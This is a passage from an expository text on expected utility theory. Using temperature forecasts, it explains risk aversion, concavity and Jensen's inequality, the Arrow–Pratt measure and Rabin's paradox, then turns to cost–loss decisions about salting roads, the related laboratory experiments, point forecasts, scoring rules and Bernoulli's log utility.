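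The *risk premium* is the average minus the certainty equivalent, here about 1.4 °C for Ada and −1.4 °C for Ben. When the outcomes are incomes, the HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes the premium as the most an agent would give up to avoid the risk.

These figures depend on the straight lines. If we know only Ada's three utilities, and that each further degree adds no more utility than the one before, her certainty equivalent could be anywhere from 11.7 to 13.6 °C. It is lowest if most of her utility comes from the first degree or two above 10 °C. Even 13.6 °C is below the average, so she accepts a temperature below the average in any case.

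### Jensen's inequality

A function is *concave* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs above the graph, and *convex* if the line never runs below it. A function whose graph is a straight line is both. Ada's u is concave because it gets less steep as the temperature rises, and Ben's is convex because it gets steeper.

An expected-utility agent is risk averse exactly when u is concave. One half of this claim is *Jensen's inequality*, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen: if u is concave, the utility of a forecast's average is at least as high as the average of its utilities. To prove it, let m be the average temperature. Because u is concave, we can draw a straight line that touches the graph at m and nowhere runs below it. If k is the slope of this line, then for every temperature x

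u(x) ≤ u(m) + k(x − m).

Averaging both sides over the forecast turns the left-hand side into the forecast's expected utility and the right-hand side into u(m), because the average of x − m is zero. For Ada and the mixed forecast, we can use a line with slope 0.1 through her utility at 15 °C. Its height is 0.2 at 10 °C and 1.2 at 20 °C, which average 0.7, while her actual utilities of 0 and 1 average 0.5.

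The other half, that risk-averse agents have a concave u, follows from the definition of concavity. If u is not concave, there are two temperatures for which the line between their points on the graph runs above the graph at some temperature in between. Consider the forecast that allows only those two temperatures and has the one in between as its average. Its expected utility is the height of the line at that average, and the utility of the average is the height of the graph there. The agent therefore prefers the forecast to its average and is not risk averse. Reversing the inequalities in both arguments shows that risk-seeking agents are those with a convex u, and risk-neutral agents have a u whose graph is a straight line.

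Some utility functions are concave in one part and convex in another. Stefánsson recounts in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* how Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a function in 1948 to explain why people both gamble in casinos and insure their houses. Their utility function for money is convex where small sums are involved and concave where large ones are.

### Spreads that keep the average

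The definition of risk aversion so far covers only choices between a forecast and a certain temperature, but often both options are uncertain. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked when an uncertain quantity Y is "more variable" than another, X, and noted at least four intuitive answers. Y might equal X plus noise, every risk-averse agent might prefer X to Y, Y might have more weight in the tails of its distribution, or Y might have a larger *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the average.

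Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that for quantities with the same average, the first three answers agree. A change to a more variable forecast in this sense is called a *mean-preserving spread*. For instance, moving a quarter of the steady forecast's probability to 10 °C and another quarter to 20 °C gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and lowers Ada's expected utility by 0.1. Moving the remaining half in equal parts to 10 °C and 20 °C gives the mixed forecast and lowers her expected utility by another 0.1. Ben's expected utility rises by 0.1 each time.

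An agent with a concave utility function u never prefers a gamble with added noise to the original gamble, provided the noise averages zero at each original outcome. Suppose a forecast gives an even chance of 12 or 18 °C, and noise then adds or subtracts 2 °C with equal probability. If the first stage gives 12 °C, the agent now faces an even chance of 10 or 14 °C. This averages 12 °C, so by Jensen's inequality it is no better for the agent than 12 °C for certain. The same reasoning applies to 18 °C. Since the noise improves neither result, it doesn't improve the forecast as a whole. The argument works for any noise that meets the condition above.

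A risk-averse agent may prefer the distribution with the larger variance even when the means are equal, as De Giorgi and Mahmoud point out. Suppose one forecast gives a 20% chance of 11 °C and an 80% chance of 16 °C, and another gives an even chance of 12 °C or 18 °C. Both average 15 °C, and their variances are 4 and 9. Someone who values each degree of warmth equally up to 12 °C and is indifferent to any more has a concave utility function u and prefers the second forecast, because it never falls below 12 °C. Other risk-averse agents prefer the first, so neither forecast is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

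### A measure for small risks

A risk premium depends on the forecast as well as on the agent. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a measure that describes only the agent, at a given point on the scale:

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

Here u′(x) is the slope of u at x, and u″(x) is the rate at which the slope changes. If u is increasing and concave, its slope is positive and shrinking, so u″ is negative and the minus sign makes A positive. Dividing by the slope makes A independent of the scale we choose for utility. Multiplying all of Ada's utilities by 10 would multiply both u″ and u′ by 10, leaving A unchanged.

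The measure is useful because it predicts the premium for small risks. Take a forecast with average m and a small variance σ². Close to m, u(x) is approximately

u(m) + u′(m)(x − m) + ½u″(m)(x − m)².

Averaging over the forecast removes the middle term and leaves u(m) + ½u″(m)σ², where σ² is the variance. A guaranteed temperature π degrees below m has a utility of about u(m) − u′(m)π. If the agent finds this temperature and the forecast equally good, the premium π is about ½A(m)σ².

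The straight lines we drew for Ada don't suit this measure, because A is zero along each line and undefined at the corner between them. Instead, we can draw a smooth curve through her three utilities, with each degree adding about 84% as much utility as the one before. On this curve, A is 0.17 per degree at every temperature. Her premium for an even chance of 14 or 16 °C, which has a variance of 1, is about 0.08 °C. For the mixed forecast, which has a variance of 25, the approximation gives a premium of 2.1 °C. The exact premium is 1.9 °C, and the certainty equivalent is 13.1 °C.

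The mixed forecast's temperatures are five times as far apart as 14 and 16 °C, but she values avoiding it more than twenty times as much as avoiding the uncertainty between 14 and 16 °C. In *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) studied a related property they called size-of-risk aversion. People who have it will pay a greater percentage above the fair price to insure against larger risks.

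Risk aversion, A, can vary with wealth. Pratt discusses people who become less risk-averse as they get richer, and also considers risks measured as a proportion of a person's total assets. If the utility of wealth is its logarithm, as Bernoulli suggested, A equals 1 divided by wealth. Someone ten times as rich would then give up a tenth as much to avoid the same small risk.

We can use A to compare agents' risk aversion. For two smooth, rising utility functions, De Giorgi and Mahmoud list three equivalent conditions: the first agent's A is at least as high at every point, the first agent demands at least as large a premium for every forecast, and the first agent's u is a rising concave function of the second's. The third condition explains what happened when we cubed Ada's utilities. Her original numbers are the cube roots of the new ones, and the cube root is concave, so Ada is more risk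 averse than the person the cubed numbers describe.

### An agent with an ideal temperature

Ada and Ben always like more warmth, but most people can get too hot. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) modelled office workers' preferences with a "thermal utility function" that has a single peak between 20 and 28 °C. They asked people whether they wanted the room warmer, cooler or as it was, and took the answers to mean that u was rising, falling or level at the current temperature. They needed between 5 and 11 answers to locate a peak. These answers don't determine how a person would choose between forecasts, because many functions with different curvature have the same peak.

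Suppose Carla's ideal is 20 °C and her outcome utility is minus the squared distance from it:

u(x) = −(x − 20)².

To value a forecast with average m, we write x − 20 as (x − m) + (m − 20). Squaring this gives (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − 20) + (m − 20)². When we average over the forecast, the first term becomes the variance, the second becomes zero, and the third stays the same. So

U = −(m − 20)² − variance.

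Carla loses utility if the average temperature is away from her ideal of 20 °C, and loses more if the temperature is uncertain. An even chance of 15 or 25 °C averages 20 °C, but its variance of 25 gives it a value of −25. She prefers a guaranteed 16 °C, which has a value of −16. Her preferences depend only on the average and the variance, which is not true of risk-averse agents in general.

Carla's u is concave because its slope decreases steadily, from positive below 20 °C to negative above it. Jensen's inequality holds for any concave function, whether it rises or falls, so she is risk averse about every forecast. The Arrow and Pratt measure, however, no longer reflects this. The slope of u is −2(x − 20) and its rate of change is −2 everywhere, so A(x) = 1/(20 − x). This is 0.2 at 15 °C, undefined at 20 °C and −0.2 at 25 °C. The measure changes sign because the slope does, even though Carla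 dislikes uncertainty just as much on a hot day as on a cold one.

Certainty equivalents also need more care, because a gamble can have two of them. An even chance of 18 or 24 °C has an average of 21 °C, a variance of 9 and a value of −1 − 9 = −10. Definite temperatures of about 16.8 and 23.2 °C have the same value, since both are about 3.2 °C from the ideal of 20 °C. Subtracting them from the average gives premiums of 4.2 and −2.2 °C. A negative premium would normally indicate a taste for risk, but here it only means that the warmer equivalent is above the average. De Giorgi and Mahmoud avoid the problem by assuming that more of the outcome is always at least as good as less, which is reasonable for money but not for heat.

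Another agent, Dan, shares Carla's ideal of 20 °C, but his utility is minus the distance from it, −|x − 20|. Its graph is two straight lines that meet in a peak at that temperature.

| Forecast | Average | Variance | Carla's U | Dan's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C for certain | 16 | 0 | −16 | −4 |
| 15 °C for certain | 15 | 0 | −25 | −5 |
| 50% 10 °C, 50% 20 °C | 15 | 25 | −50 | −5 |
| 20 °C for certain | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
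| 50% 15 °C, 50% 25 °C | 20 | 25 | −25 | −5 |

Dan is indifferent between the steady and the mixed forecasts, because on the cold side of the peak each degree is worth the same to him. He does mind the spread from 20 °C for certain to an even chance of 15 or 25 °C, because here a warmer day no longer makes up for a colder one. In general, he minds a spread only if it crosses the peak. Like Carla, he prefers a certain 16 °C to the even chance of 15 or 25 °C, but by a margin of 1 on a scale where 15 °C and 20 °C differ by 5. (A gardener who mainly fears frost would need a differently shaped u, with a sharp drop at 0 °C.)

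### Averse about degrees, neutral about money

Attitudes to risk depend on the variable we use to describe the outcomes. Suppose Eva cares about tomorrow's temperature only because it determines her heating bill, which will be €10 at 10 °C, €3 at 15 °C and nothing at 20 °C. She is risk neutral about money, so we can use minus the bill as her utility, which gives −10, −3 and 0. Dividing by 10 and adding 1 turns these into 0, 0.7 and 1, which are Ada's utilities.

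Eva will therefore make the same choices as Ada among all forecasts over these three temperatures. She prefers the steady forecast because her expected bill is €3, compared with €5 under the mixed one. She is risk averse in degrees but not in euros, because the bill falls by €7 over the first five degrees and by only €3 over the next five. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit couldn't have this effect, since it stretches all parts of the scale equally.

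Stefánsson points out that expected utility theory assumes risk neutrality about utility itself, but not about the things that have utility. Someone who maximises expected utility is always indifferent between a forecast with an expected utility of 0.5 and a certain outcome with a utility of 0.5, but they can have any attitude to risk in degrees or money. Outcomes without a numerical scale, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's tea, coffee and milk, have no average, so it is meaningless to ask whether someone is risk averse about them. We also can't infer from Ada's concave u why she makes her choices. She might dislike the cold more than she likes the heat, or she might dislike uncertainty itself, which some rival theories can represent without any curvature in u.

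### Rabin's argument about small gambles

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin argued that the curvature of u cannot explain why people turn down small gambles for money. Refusing an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 seems only mildly cautious. But if someone would refuse it at any level of wealth, and they maximise the expected utility of their wealth with a concave u, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount, however large.

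The proof compares the value of successive dollars. Let a be the average utility of each of the last $10 that the person owns. Losing these would cost 10a, so the next $11 can be worth at most 10a in total, or the person would accept the gamble. After gaining $11, they would still refuse it, so the second $11 can be worth at most as much as the $10 just before them. Those are the last ten dollars of the first $11. Since u is concave, they are worth at most 10/11 of the first $11. The second $11 are therefore worth at most 10/11 of the first, the third at most 10/11 of the second, and so on. However many dollars the person gains, these amounts add up to no more than

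10a/(1 − 10/11) = 110a.

In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth with every $11 of wealth lost. A loss of $100 includes nine stretches of $10, each starting $11 below the start of the last, so it lowers utility by at least 10a × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸), or about 136a, which is more than any gain can add.

Rabin thought it absurd that the value of money would fall this fast. In a passage quoted by Stefánsson, he calculates that the 880th dollar above the person's current wealth would be worth at most 1/2000 as much as the last dollar they already have. Ada's smooth curve falls even faster, by 16% per degree, but it covers only ten degrees, whereas each $11 step is tiny compared with what people earn and save.

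The result also holds in a weaker form for people who refuse the same gamble only within a limited range of wealth, which addresses the objection that nobody refuses it at every level. According to Stefánsson, if a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever their wealth is at most $300,000, then with $290,000 or less they must also turn down an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $540 billion billion.

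The economist Paul Samuelson had made a similar point in 1963. Someone who would turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, whatever the results of earlier bets, must also turn down a hundred such bets in a row. They would refuse the hundredth bet after any result of the first 99, so they would rather have 99 bets than 100. By the same reasoning, they would rather have 98 than 99, and so on down to none. Yet the hundred bets have an average total gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

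Rabin's premise is that people refuse small gambles at very different levels of wealth. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Cox and colleagues asked 41 German students to choose between a certain sum and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. Most took the certain sum at all six levels tested, from €3,000 to €110,000. Although each student had only a small chance of playing for real money, the results support the premise.

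A second reply is to accept the premise but question what u measures. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises Cox and Sadiraj as arguing that the problem arises if utility depends on wealth, but not if it depends on income. A person could then value gains and losses the same way however rich they were, and refusing a gamble at one level of wealth would no longer restrict the value of large gains at another. The axioms allow this because they don't specify what an outcome is. Bleichrodt and colleagues answer that most economists take expected utility theory to be about final wealth, and that utility of income is another name for *reference dependence*, the idea that people judge outcomes as changes from a starting point. On this view, the reply keeps the theory's name but gives up an important part of it. The dispute is partly about words, but anyone who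 adopts the reply has to treat the same bank balance as a different outcome depending on where the person started.

Others have kept final wealth but given up expected utility. An agent who gives a 50% chance of the better result a weight below 10/21, or about 48%, refuses the $10 and $11 gamble even if u is linear. However, Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

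Rabin favoured *loss aversion*, a form of reference dependence in which losses count for more than gains of the same size. If losses count twice as much, an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −4.5, and the agent refuses it. But the agent would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining anything above $200, so refusing the small gamble no longer has the absurd consequence of refusing the larger one however much could be won.

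Bleichrodt and colleagues tested these explanations on 77 students in Rotterdam, of whom 88% refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. The students' choices implied that u was straight for amounts of this size and that losses counted about twice as much as gains. The researchers then raised each student's chance of winning, to 63% on average, to offset how that student weighted probabilities, but 74% still refused.

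Researchers also offered students one choice in two versions. In the first, students received €11 and chose between keeping it and taking a roughly even chance of gaining another €11 or losing €10. In the second, they received €1 and chose between another €10 for certain and a roughly even chance of another €21 or nothing. Both versions offer a choice between ending with €11 for certain and a gamble between €22 and €1, so a utility function for final wealth must rank the options the same way in both. But 78% rejected the gamble in the first version and 62% in the second.

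This difference is evidence for reference dependence, though it is not large and the sample was small. Most students still rejected the gamble when it involved no apparent loss. Bleichrodt and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to give too little weight to the chance of the better result when they see both results as gains. Loss aversion would then explain the refusals of Rabin's original gamble, but not every refusal of a small gamble.

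## Choosing an action from a real temperature forecast

Ada and Ben chose between forecasts, but people usually get one forecast and have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a road manager must decide whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. Salting and not salting turn the same forecast into two different lists of possible costs, each with its own probabilities, and the manager chooses between these lists.

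### The cost and loss rule

Salting costs C whether or not the road freezes. If the manager doesn't salt and the road freezes, the damage costs L. Suppose first that salt prevents all the damage and that the manager wants the lowest expected cost, so her utility for each outcome is minus its cost. Let p be the chance that the road freezes.

| Action | Cost if frost | Cost if no frost | Expected cost |
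|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | C | C | C |
| Don't salt | L | 0 | pL |

Salting is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If salting costs $1,000 and an untreated frost costs $6,000, she should salt when the chance of frost is above 1/6, or about 16.7%. If a frost still does damage R on a salted road, the expected cost of salting is C + pR, and the threshold becomes C/(L − R), which is the cost of salting divided by the loss it prevents in a frost.

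Although this manager minimises expected cost, her preferences between weather forecasts violate the independence axiom. She is indifferent between a 30% and a 50% chance of frost, because she salts in both cases and pays $1,000. If each forecast is mixed in equal parts with one that rules out frost, and she has to decide before she knows which part of the mixture applies, the chances of frost become 15% and 25%. At 15% she doesn't salt, and her expected cost is $900. At 25% she salts and pays $1,000. So she prefers the first mixture, although independence requires her to be indifferent. This happens because her costs depend on her action as well as the temperature, and she adapts her action to the forecast. Her preferences between lists of costs still satisfy all four axioms.

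### Why one temperature is not enough

Many weather forecasts state a single temperature, but to apply the rule, the manager needs the chance of 0 °C or lower. That chance depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average m and standard deviation s (the square root of the variance). The chance of frost is then Φ(−m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

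| Average | Standard deviation | Chance of frost |
|---|---|---|
| +2 °C | 3 °C | 25% |
| +1 °C | 0.5 °C | 2% |
| +1 °C | 3 °C | 37% |
| −1 °C | 3 °C | 63% |
| −1 °C | 0.5 °C | 98% |

With a threshold of 1/6, the manager should salt on the first night in the table but not on the second, although the first is a degree warmer on average.

Odbert and Shapland (2018) give two real cases of this kind in *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts*, a set of slides from the UK's Met Office. For a road in Norfolk, the single-number forecast of the lowest surface temperature was 3 °C, which suggests doing nothing, but the chance of frost was 10%. For a road in Herefordshire, the forecast was only 0.5 °C, but the chance of frost was 0%. Odbert and Shapland suggest being ready in Norfolk and perhaps not treating the road in Herefordshire. They also ask at what probability a manager should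 act. Under the cost and loss rule, a 10% chance of frost is enough to justify salting if an untreated frost costs more than ten times as much as salting.

Suppose the manager has run out of salt. She now cares only whether the road freezes, so we can set u to 0 for every temperature at or below 0 °C and to 1 for every temperature above it. This is a *threshold utility*, and its average over a forecast is the chance of no frost. If the average temperature is +1 °C, she prefers the forecast with the smaller standard deviation, because it lowers the chance of frost from 37% to 2%. If the average is −1 °C, she prefers the larger standard deviation, because it gives the road a better chance of staying free of ice. If the average is 0 °C, she is indifferent, because the chance of frost is 50% for either standard deviation.

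So the same person prefers less uncertainty on one night and more on another, although her u stays the same. Her u is neither concave nor convex, and she is neither risk averse nor risk seeking in general. If she had salt, she would use it under both −1 °C forecasts and pay the same amount, so she would no longer have reason to prefer the more uncertain one.

### The salting experiments

Although the rule is simple, including a probability in a forecast might not improve people's decisions, because they might misunderstand the number or ignore it. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) tested this in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* with 51 students, who each managed an imaginary road company for three games of 30 nights. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. The penalty for an untreated frost ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays, so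 salting had the lower expected cost when the chance of frost was above 50% on Saturdays or 10% on Wednesdays. At the end, the researchers picked one game at random and paid each student a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left.

One group saw a single temperature and knew only that the average error was about 2 °F (1.1 °C). A second group also saw the standard error for each night, and a third saw both the standard error and the chance of frost. The second and third groups' decisions had a higher expected profit and less variance than the first group's. The third group did no better than the second, which suggests that these students could judge the chance of frost well enough from the temperature and its standard error. The advantage was clear in the first game and weak in the third. One reason is that the forecasts in the third game gave fewer chances to benefit from the extra information.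 The cheapest rule and the crude rule of salting within 2 °F of freezing differed on only three nights in that game, compared with six in the first.

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a version of the task with a constant penalty. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes three such experiments. In the first, 304 students made 120 decisions each. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and an untreated frost cost $6,000. Everyone saw a temperature. Some also saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others saw advice from a computer that recommended salting when the chance of frost was 17% or more, but didn't state the chance.

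Each student faced 60 forecasts with an average error of 3.26 °F (1.8 °C) and 60 with the same stated temperatures but twice the spread. LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost at the time, because the final balance also depended on luck. The table shows how much more the average decision cost than the cheapest policy, for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| Information | Smaller errors | Larger errors |
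|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

Doubling the spread raised the chance of frost to at least 26% on every night, so salting every night was the cheapest policy. LeClerc compared the students' decisions on the 22 nights when salting was right with either spread. Students who saw a probability salted 72% of the time with the larger spread, up from 64% with the smaller one. Those who didn't see one salted 58% of the time, down from 63%, perhaps because they had stopped trusting the forecasts.

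Seeing a percentage made no significant difference among students who started with the less accurate forecasts. When the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, which made salting only slightly cheaper than not salting, students who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only a temperature. Much of the percentage group's overall advantage came from not wasting salt when frost was unlikely.

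The advice was correct by the cost and loss rule, but students mostly ignored it. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the calculation to one group and the long-run benefit to another, but neither explanation lowered expected costs significantly. A third experiment, with 178 students, combined advice with a probability. This lowered the average expected cost to between $1,034 and $1,054, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc regards the combination as the best format, but *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) had reported that adding advice to a probability brought no further improvement. The third experiment couldn't settle this by itself because none of its groups saw a probability without advice.

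### False alarms and numeracy

People may ignore good advice because it often seems wrong afterwards. If a manager salts whenever the chance of frost is exactly 20%, four out of five of those nights will have no frost. In LeClerc's first experiment, the computer recommended salting on 42 of the 60 nights with smaller errors, and 25 of those 42 nights had no frost. On average, students followed the advice for only three nights before giving up on it.

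LeClerc then ran an experiment with 388 students, 60 nights and a penalty of $5,000, which makes 20% the cheapest threshold. The computer recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% reduced the share of false alarms among its recommendations from 68% to 53%, but it also meant missing more frosts. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports that very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate had no significant effect. Stating the chance of frost helped more. At the 20% threshold, it lowered the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 (always following the advice would have cost $920), and students followed the advice more often.

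Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, asked whether probabilities help only people who are good with numbers. In an online experiment with 261 people, the forecast format had no significant effect on expected cost. People who scored higher on a numeracy test made better decisions with every format, including those without a probability, so numeracy may help with weighing costs as well as reading forecasts. All participants received $1 however well they did, and Grounds suggests they may have had too little reason to think carefully.

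Probabilities again improved decisions in an experiment with 421 students, who were offered a bonus for good results. The average expected cost was $1,100 for students who saw only a temperature, $1,051 for those who also saw a probability, and $1,021 for those who saw a probability and advice. This time, numeracy predicted expected cost only for students who saw a probability without advice. Across three experiments, Grounds found no group that made substantially worse decisions when shown a probability.

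Apart from the one by Roulston and colleagues, all these salting experiments come from the University of Washington, so independent replications would be valuable. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) studied a similar decision, whether to spend $1,000 on blankets for alpacas or risk losing $5,000 in a frost. They showed participants several forecasts that disagreed about the chance of frost, rather than comparing forecasts with and without probabilities. In three preregistered experiments, participants tended to give more weight to the worst forecast than to the best one when the forecasts were evenly spread. If most forecasts lay close together, participants could discount the one that stood apart. The cost and loss rule requires a single value of p, so the decision maker can't apply it here without first combining the forecasts.

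### What the experiments assume about utility

The salting experiments show that many people can use a stated probability to lower their expected costs, but not what utilities those people have. Roulston and colleagues used payments to give participants a preference and studied how well they pursued it, "as opposed to studying what the preferences might be".

The threshold can change with any other utility function for money. Salting is better when p times the utility lost by paying L exceeds the utility lost by paying C. If losing $6,000 lowers someone's utility ten times as much as losing $1,000, they should salt at any chance above 10%. If it lowers their utility only 3.2 times as much, they should salt only when the chance is above about 31%.

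A threshold of 31% is about the average that some students reported in LeClerc's first experiment. Of the 77 students who saw percentages and answered a question about their strategy, 20 mentioned a chance of frost at which they salted. These students may have failed to work out the cheapest threshold. Only two of the 155 students who saw a percentage or a number of days mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. They may also have minded the penalty less than its size suggests, or treated a 20% chance as if it were smaller. We can't tell from a single threshold which explanation is right. Grounds acknowledges that calling a decision an error assumes that the value of money is linear, and that apparent errors may result from a participant's own utility function. A questionnaire about financial risk-taking did not predict the students' decisions, but it is only a rough guide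 to the shape of u.

The payments could also encourage risk-taking. LeClerc's students earned a real dollar for every $1,000 of their final balance above $24,000, the amount left after salting every night. Below that they earned nothing, so a student who had fallen far behind had no cash to lose by gambling and might still win some. For that student, leaving the road unsalted could maximise expected earnings even if it increased the expected cost in the game. LeClerc noticed that many budgets had run out by the last 30 nights and left those nights out of the main comparison, partly because students might have become more willing to take risks. In Grounds's experiment with students, only 131 of the 421 earned any bonus.

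### The best single-number forecast

Forecasters may still want to publish one number, because it is easier to communicate than a distribution. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) showed that the best number depends on the *loss function*, which measures how bad it is to predict x when the temperature turns out to be y. The best prediction is the x with the lowest expected loss under the forecaster's probabilities.

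If the loss is the squared error, (x − y)², the best prediction is the average. If it is the absolute error, |x − y|, the best prediction is the *median*, a temperature with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. For a forecast of 50% 10 °C and 50% 20 °C, the best prediction under squared error is 15 °C, even though that temperature can't occur. Under absolute error, every prediction from 10 to 20 °C is equally good, because the average error is always 5 °C. If only an exact hit counts, the best prediction is either 10 or 20 °C.

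Errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other. Suppose each degree by which a prediction is too warm is five times as bad as each degree by which it is too cold. Lowering the prediction x slightly reduces the penalty by five units per degree when the actual temperature y is below x, and increases it by one unit per degree when y is above x. The expected changes balance when 5 × P(y < x) = P(y > x), so the best prediction is the x for which the chance of a lower temperature is 1/6. A number defined by the probability below it is called a *quantile*, so this x is the 1/6 quantile of the forecast.

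The road manager whose threshold is 1/6 needs only this quantile, because it is below 0 °C exactly when the chance of frost is more than 1/6. It is −0.9 °C for the normal forecast with an average of +2 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, so she should salt. It is +0.5 °C for the one with an average of +1 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so she shouldn't. But the same number may be useless to someone else. In the experiment by Roulston and colleagues, the managers had a threshold of 50% on Saturdays and needed the median. On Wednesdays their threshold was 10%, so they needed the temperature with a 10% chance of anything colder.

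Someone who hires a forecaster should therefore say which number they want or how they will penalise errors. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) leaves this choice to the decision maker. A loss function is *consistent* for the average, for example, if stating the average always gives the lowest expected loss. Gneiting notes that squared error is only one of a whole family of such functions. Members of this family have the form

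φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is a convex function and φ′ is its slope. If φ(t) = t², this is the squared error.

A certainty equivalent, such as Ada's 13.6 °C for the mixed forecast, also summarises a forecast in a single number. But it depends on how much she likes different temperatures, while the best prediction depends on how bad different errors are.

### Scoring rules and utility functions

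A *scoring rule* grades a whole probability forecast after we know what happened. One example is the Brier score for a forecast of frost, which is (q − 1)² if there is frost and q² if there isn't, where q is the stated chance and lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% gets 0.5625 if the road freezes and 0.0625 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes that the chance is p, the expected score is

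p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is lowest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. A scoring rule is called *proper* if stating one's true beliefs is always an optimal strategy.

A utility function ranks forecasts by how much an agent would like to face them, before the temperature is known. A "better forecast" can therefore mean a more accurate one or one the agent would rather face. If a forecaster says that 10 °C is certain and it is 10 °C, the forecast gets a perfect score under any sensible scoring rule, yet Ada likes it less than any other forecast over her three temperatures. She would rather have faced a certain forecast of 20 °C, but only if it was true, since announcing 20 °C doesn't change the temperature.

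We can nevertheless construct a scoring rule from an agent's utilities. Suppose the road manager salts when the stated chance of frost is above 1/6, and we score the forecast by her resulting cost. If the true chance is 25% and the forecaster says so, she salts and pays $1,000. If the forecaster says 10%, she doesn't salt, and her expected cost is $1,500. An honest forecast always gives her the lowest expected cost, so this scoring rule is proper. But she would also have salted, and paid the same $1,000, if the forecaster had said 90%. We therefore can't tell from her costs whether the forecaster exaggerated, while the Brier score would on average penalise the exaggeration.

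## Whether utility also measures how much better one outcome is than another

Ada's utilities for 10, 15 and 20 °C are 0, 0.7 and 1, so she will give up a certain 15 °C for a gamble between 10 and 20 °C only if the chance of 20 °C is at least 70%. Suppose she also considers the step from 10 to 15 °C and the step from 15 to 20 °C equally large improvements to her day. Judged by her utilities, the first step would be more than twice as large as the second. Either she is making a mistake, or u measures something other than the size of improvements.

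### Two directions of explanation

Daniel Bernoulli started with the worth of definite outcomes. In an example from his 1738 paper, a poor man gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, although it pays 10,000 on average, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He reasoned that the same sum is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

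Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is proportional to its size and inversely proportional to what the person already owns. If w is wealth and u is its utility, then du = k dw/w, so u is a multiple of log w plus a constant. He valued gambles by the average of u. With a logarithm, an even chance of two levels of wealth is as good as having the square root of their product for certain. If the poor man owns 1,000 ducats, the ticket leaves him with 1,000 or 21,000, which is as good as about 4,583 for certain. The ticket is therefore worth about 3,583 ducats to him. A rich man with 100,000 ducats who buys it for 9,000 ends up with 91,000 or 111,000, which is as good as about 100,504 for certain, so he gains slightly.

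The same formula solved a puzzle now known as the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player gets 1 ducat if this happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay very much to play. By Bernoulli's formula, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing else and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000.

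Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, made a similar argument from Weber's law in the psychology of perception, which holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Sinn inferred that a short-sighted maximiser of expected utility judges risks by their size relative to wealth, as people with a logarithmic u do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived the numbers from preferences between gambles. On their approach, Ada's u(15) is 0.7 because of preferences like the one she has for the steady forecast, so the number doesn't explain that preference. They sometimes wrote about differences in utility, but Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, quotes a footnote in which they explain that they do so "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion". In 1951 Arrow denied that the numbers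 measure any intrinsic amount of good, and he considered a scale of such amounts meaningless even without risk. Wakker suspects that von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to leave room for a later theory that would connect the numbers to such amounts.

### Value without risk

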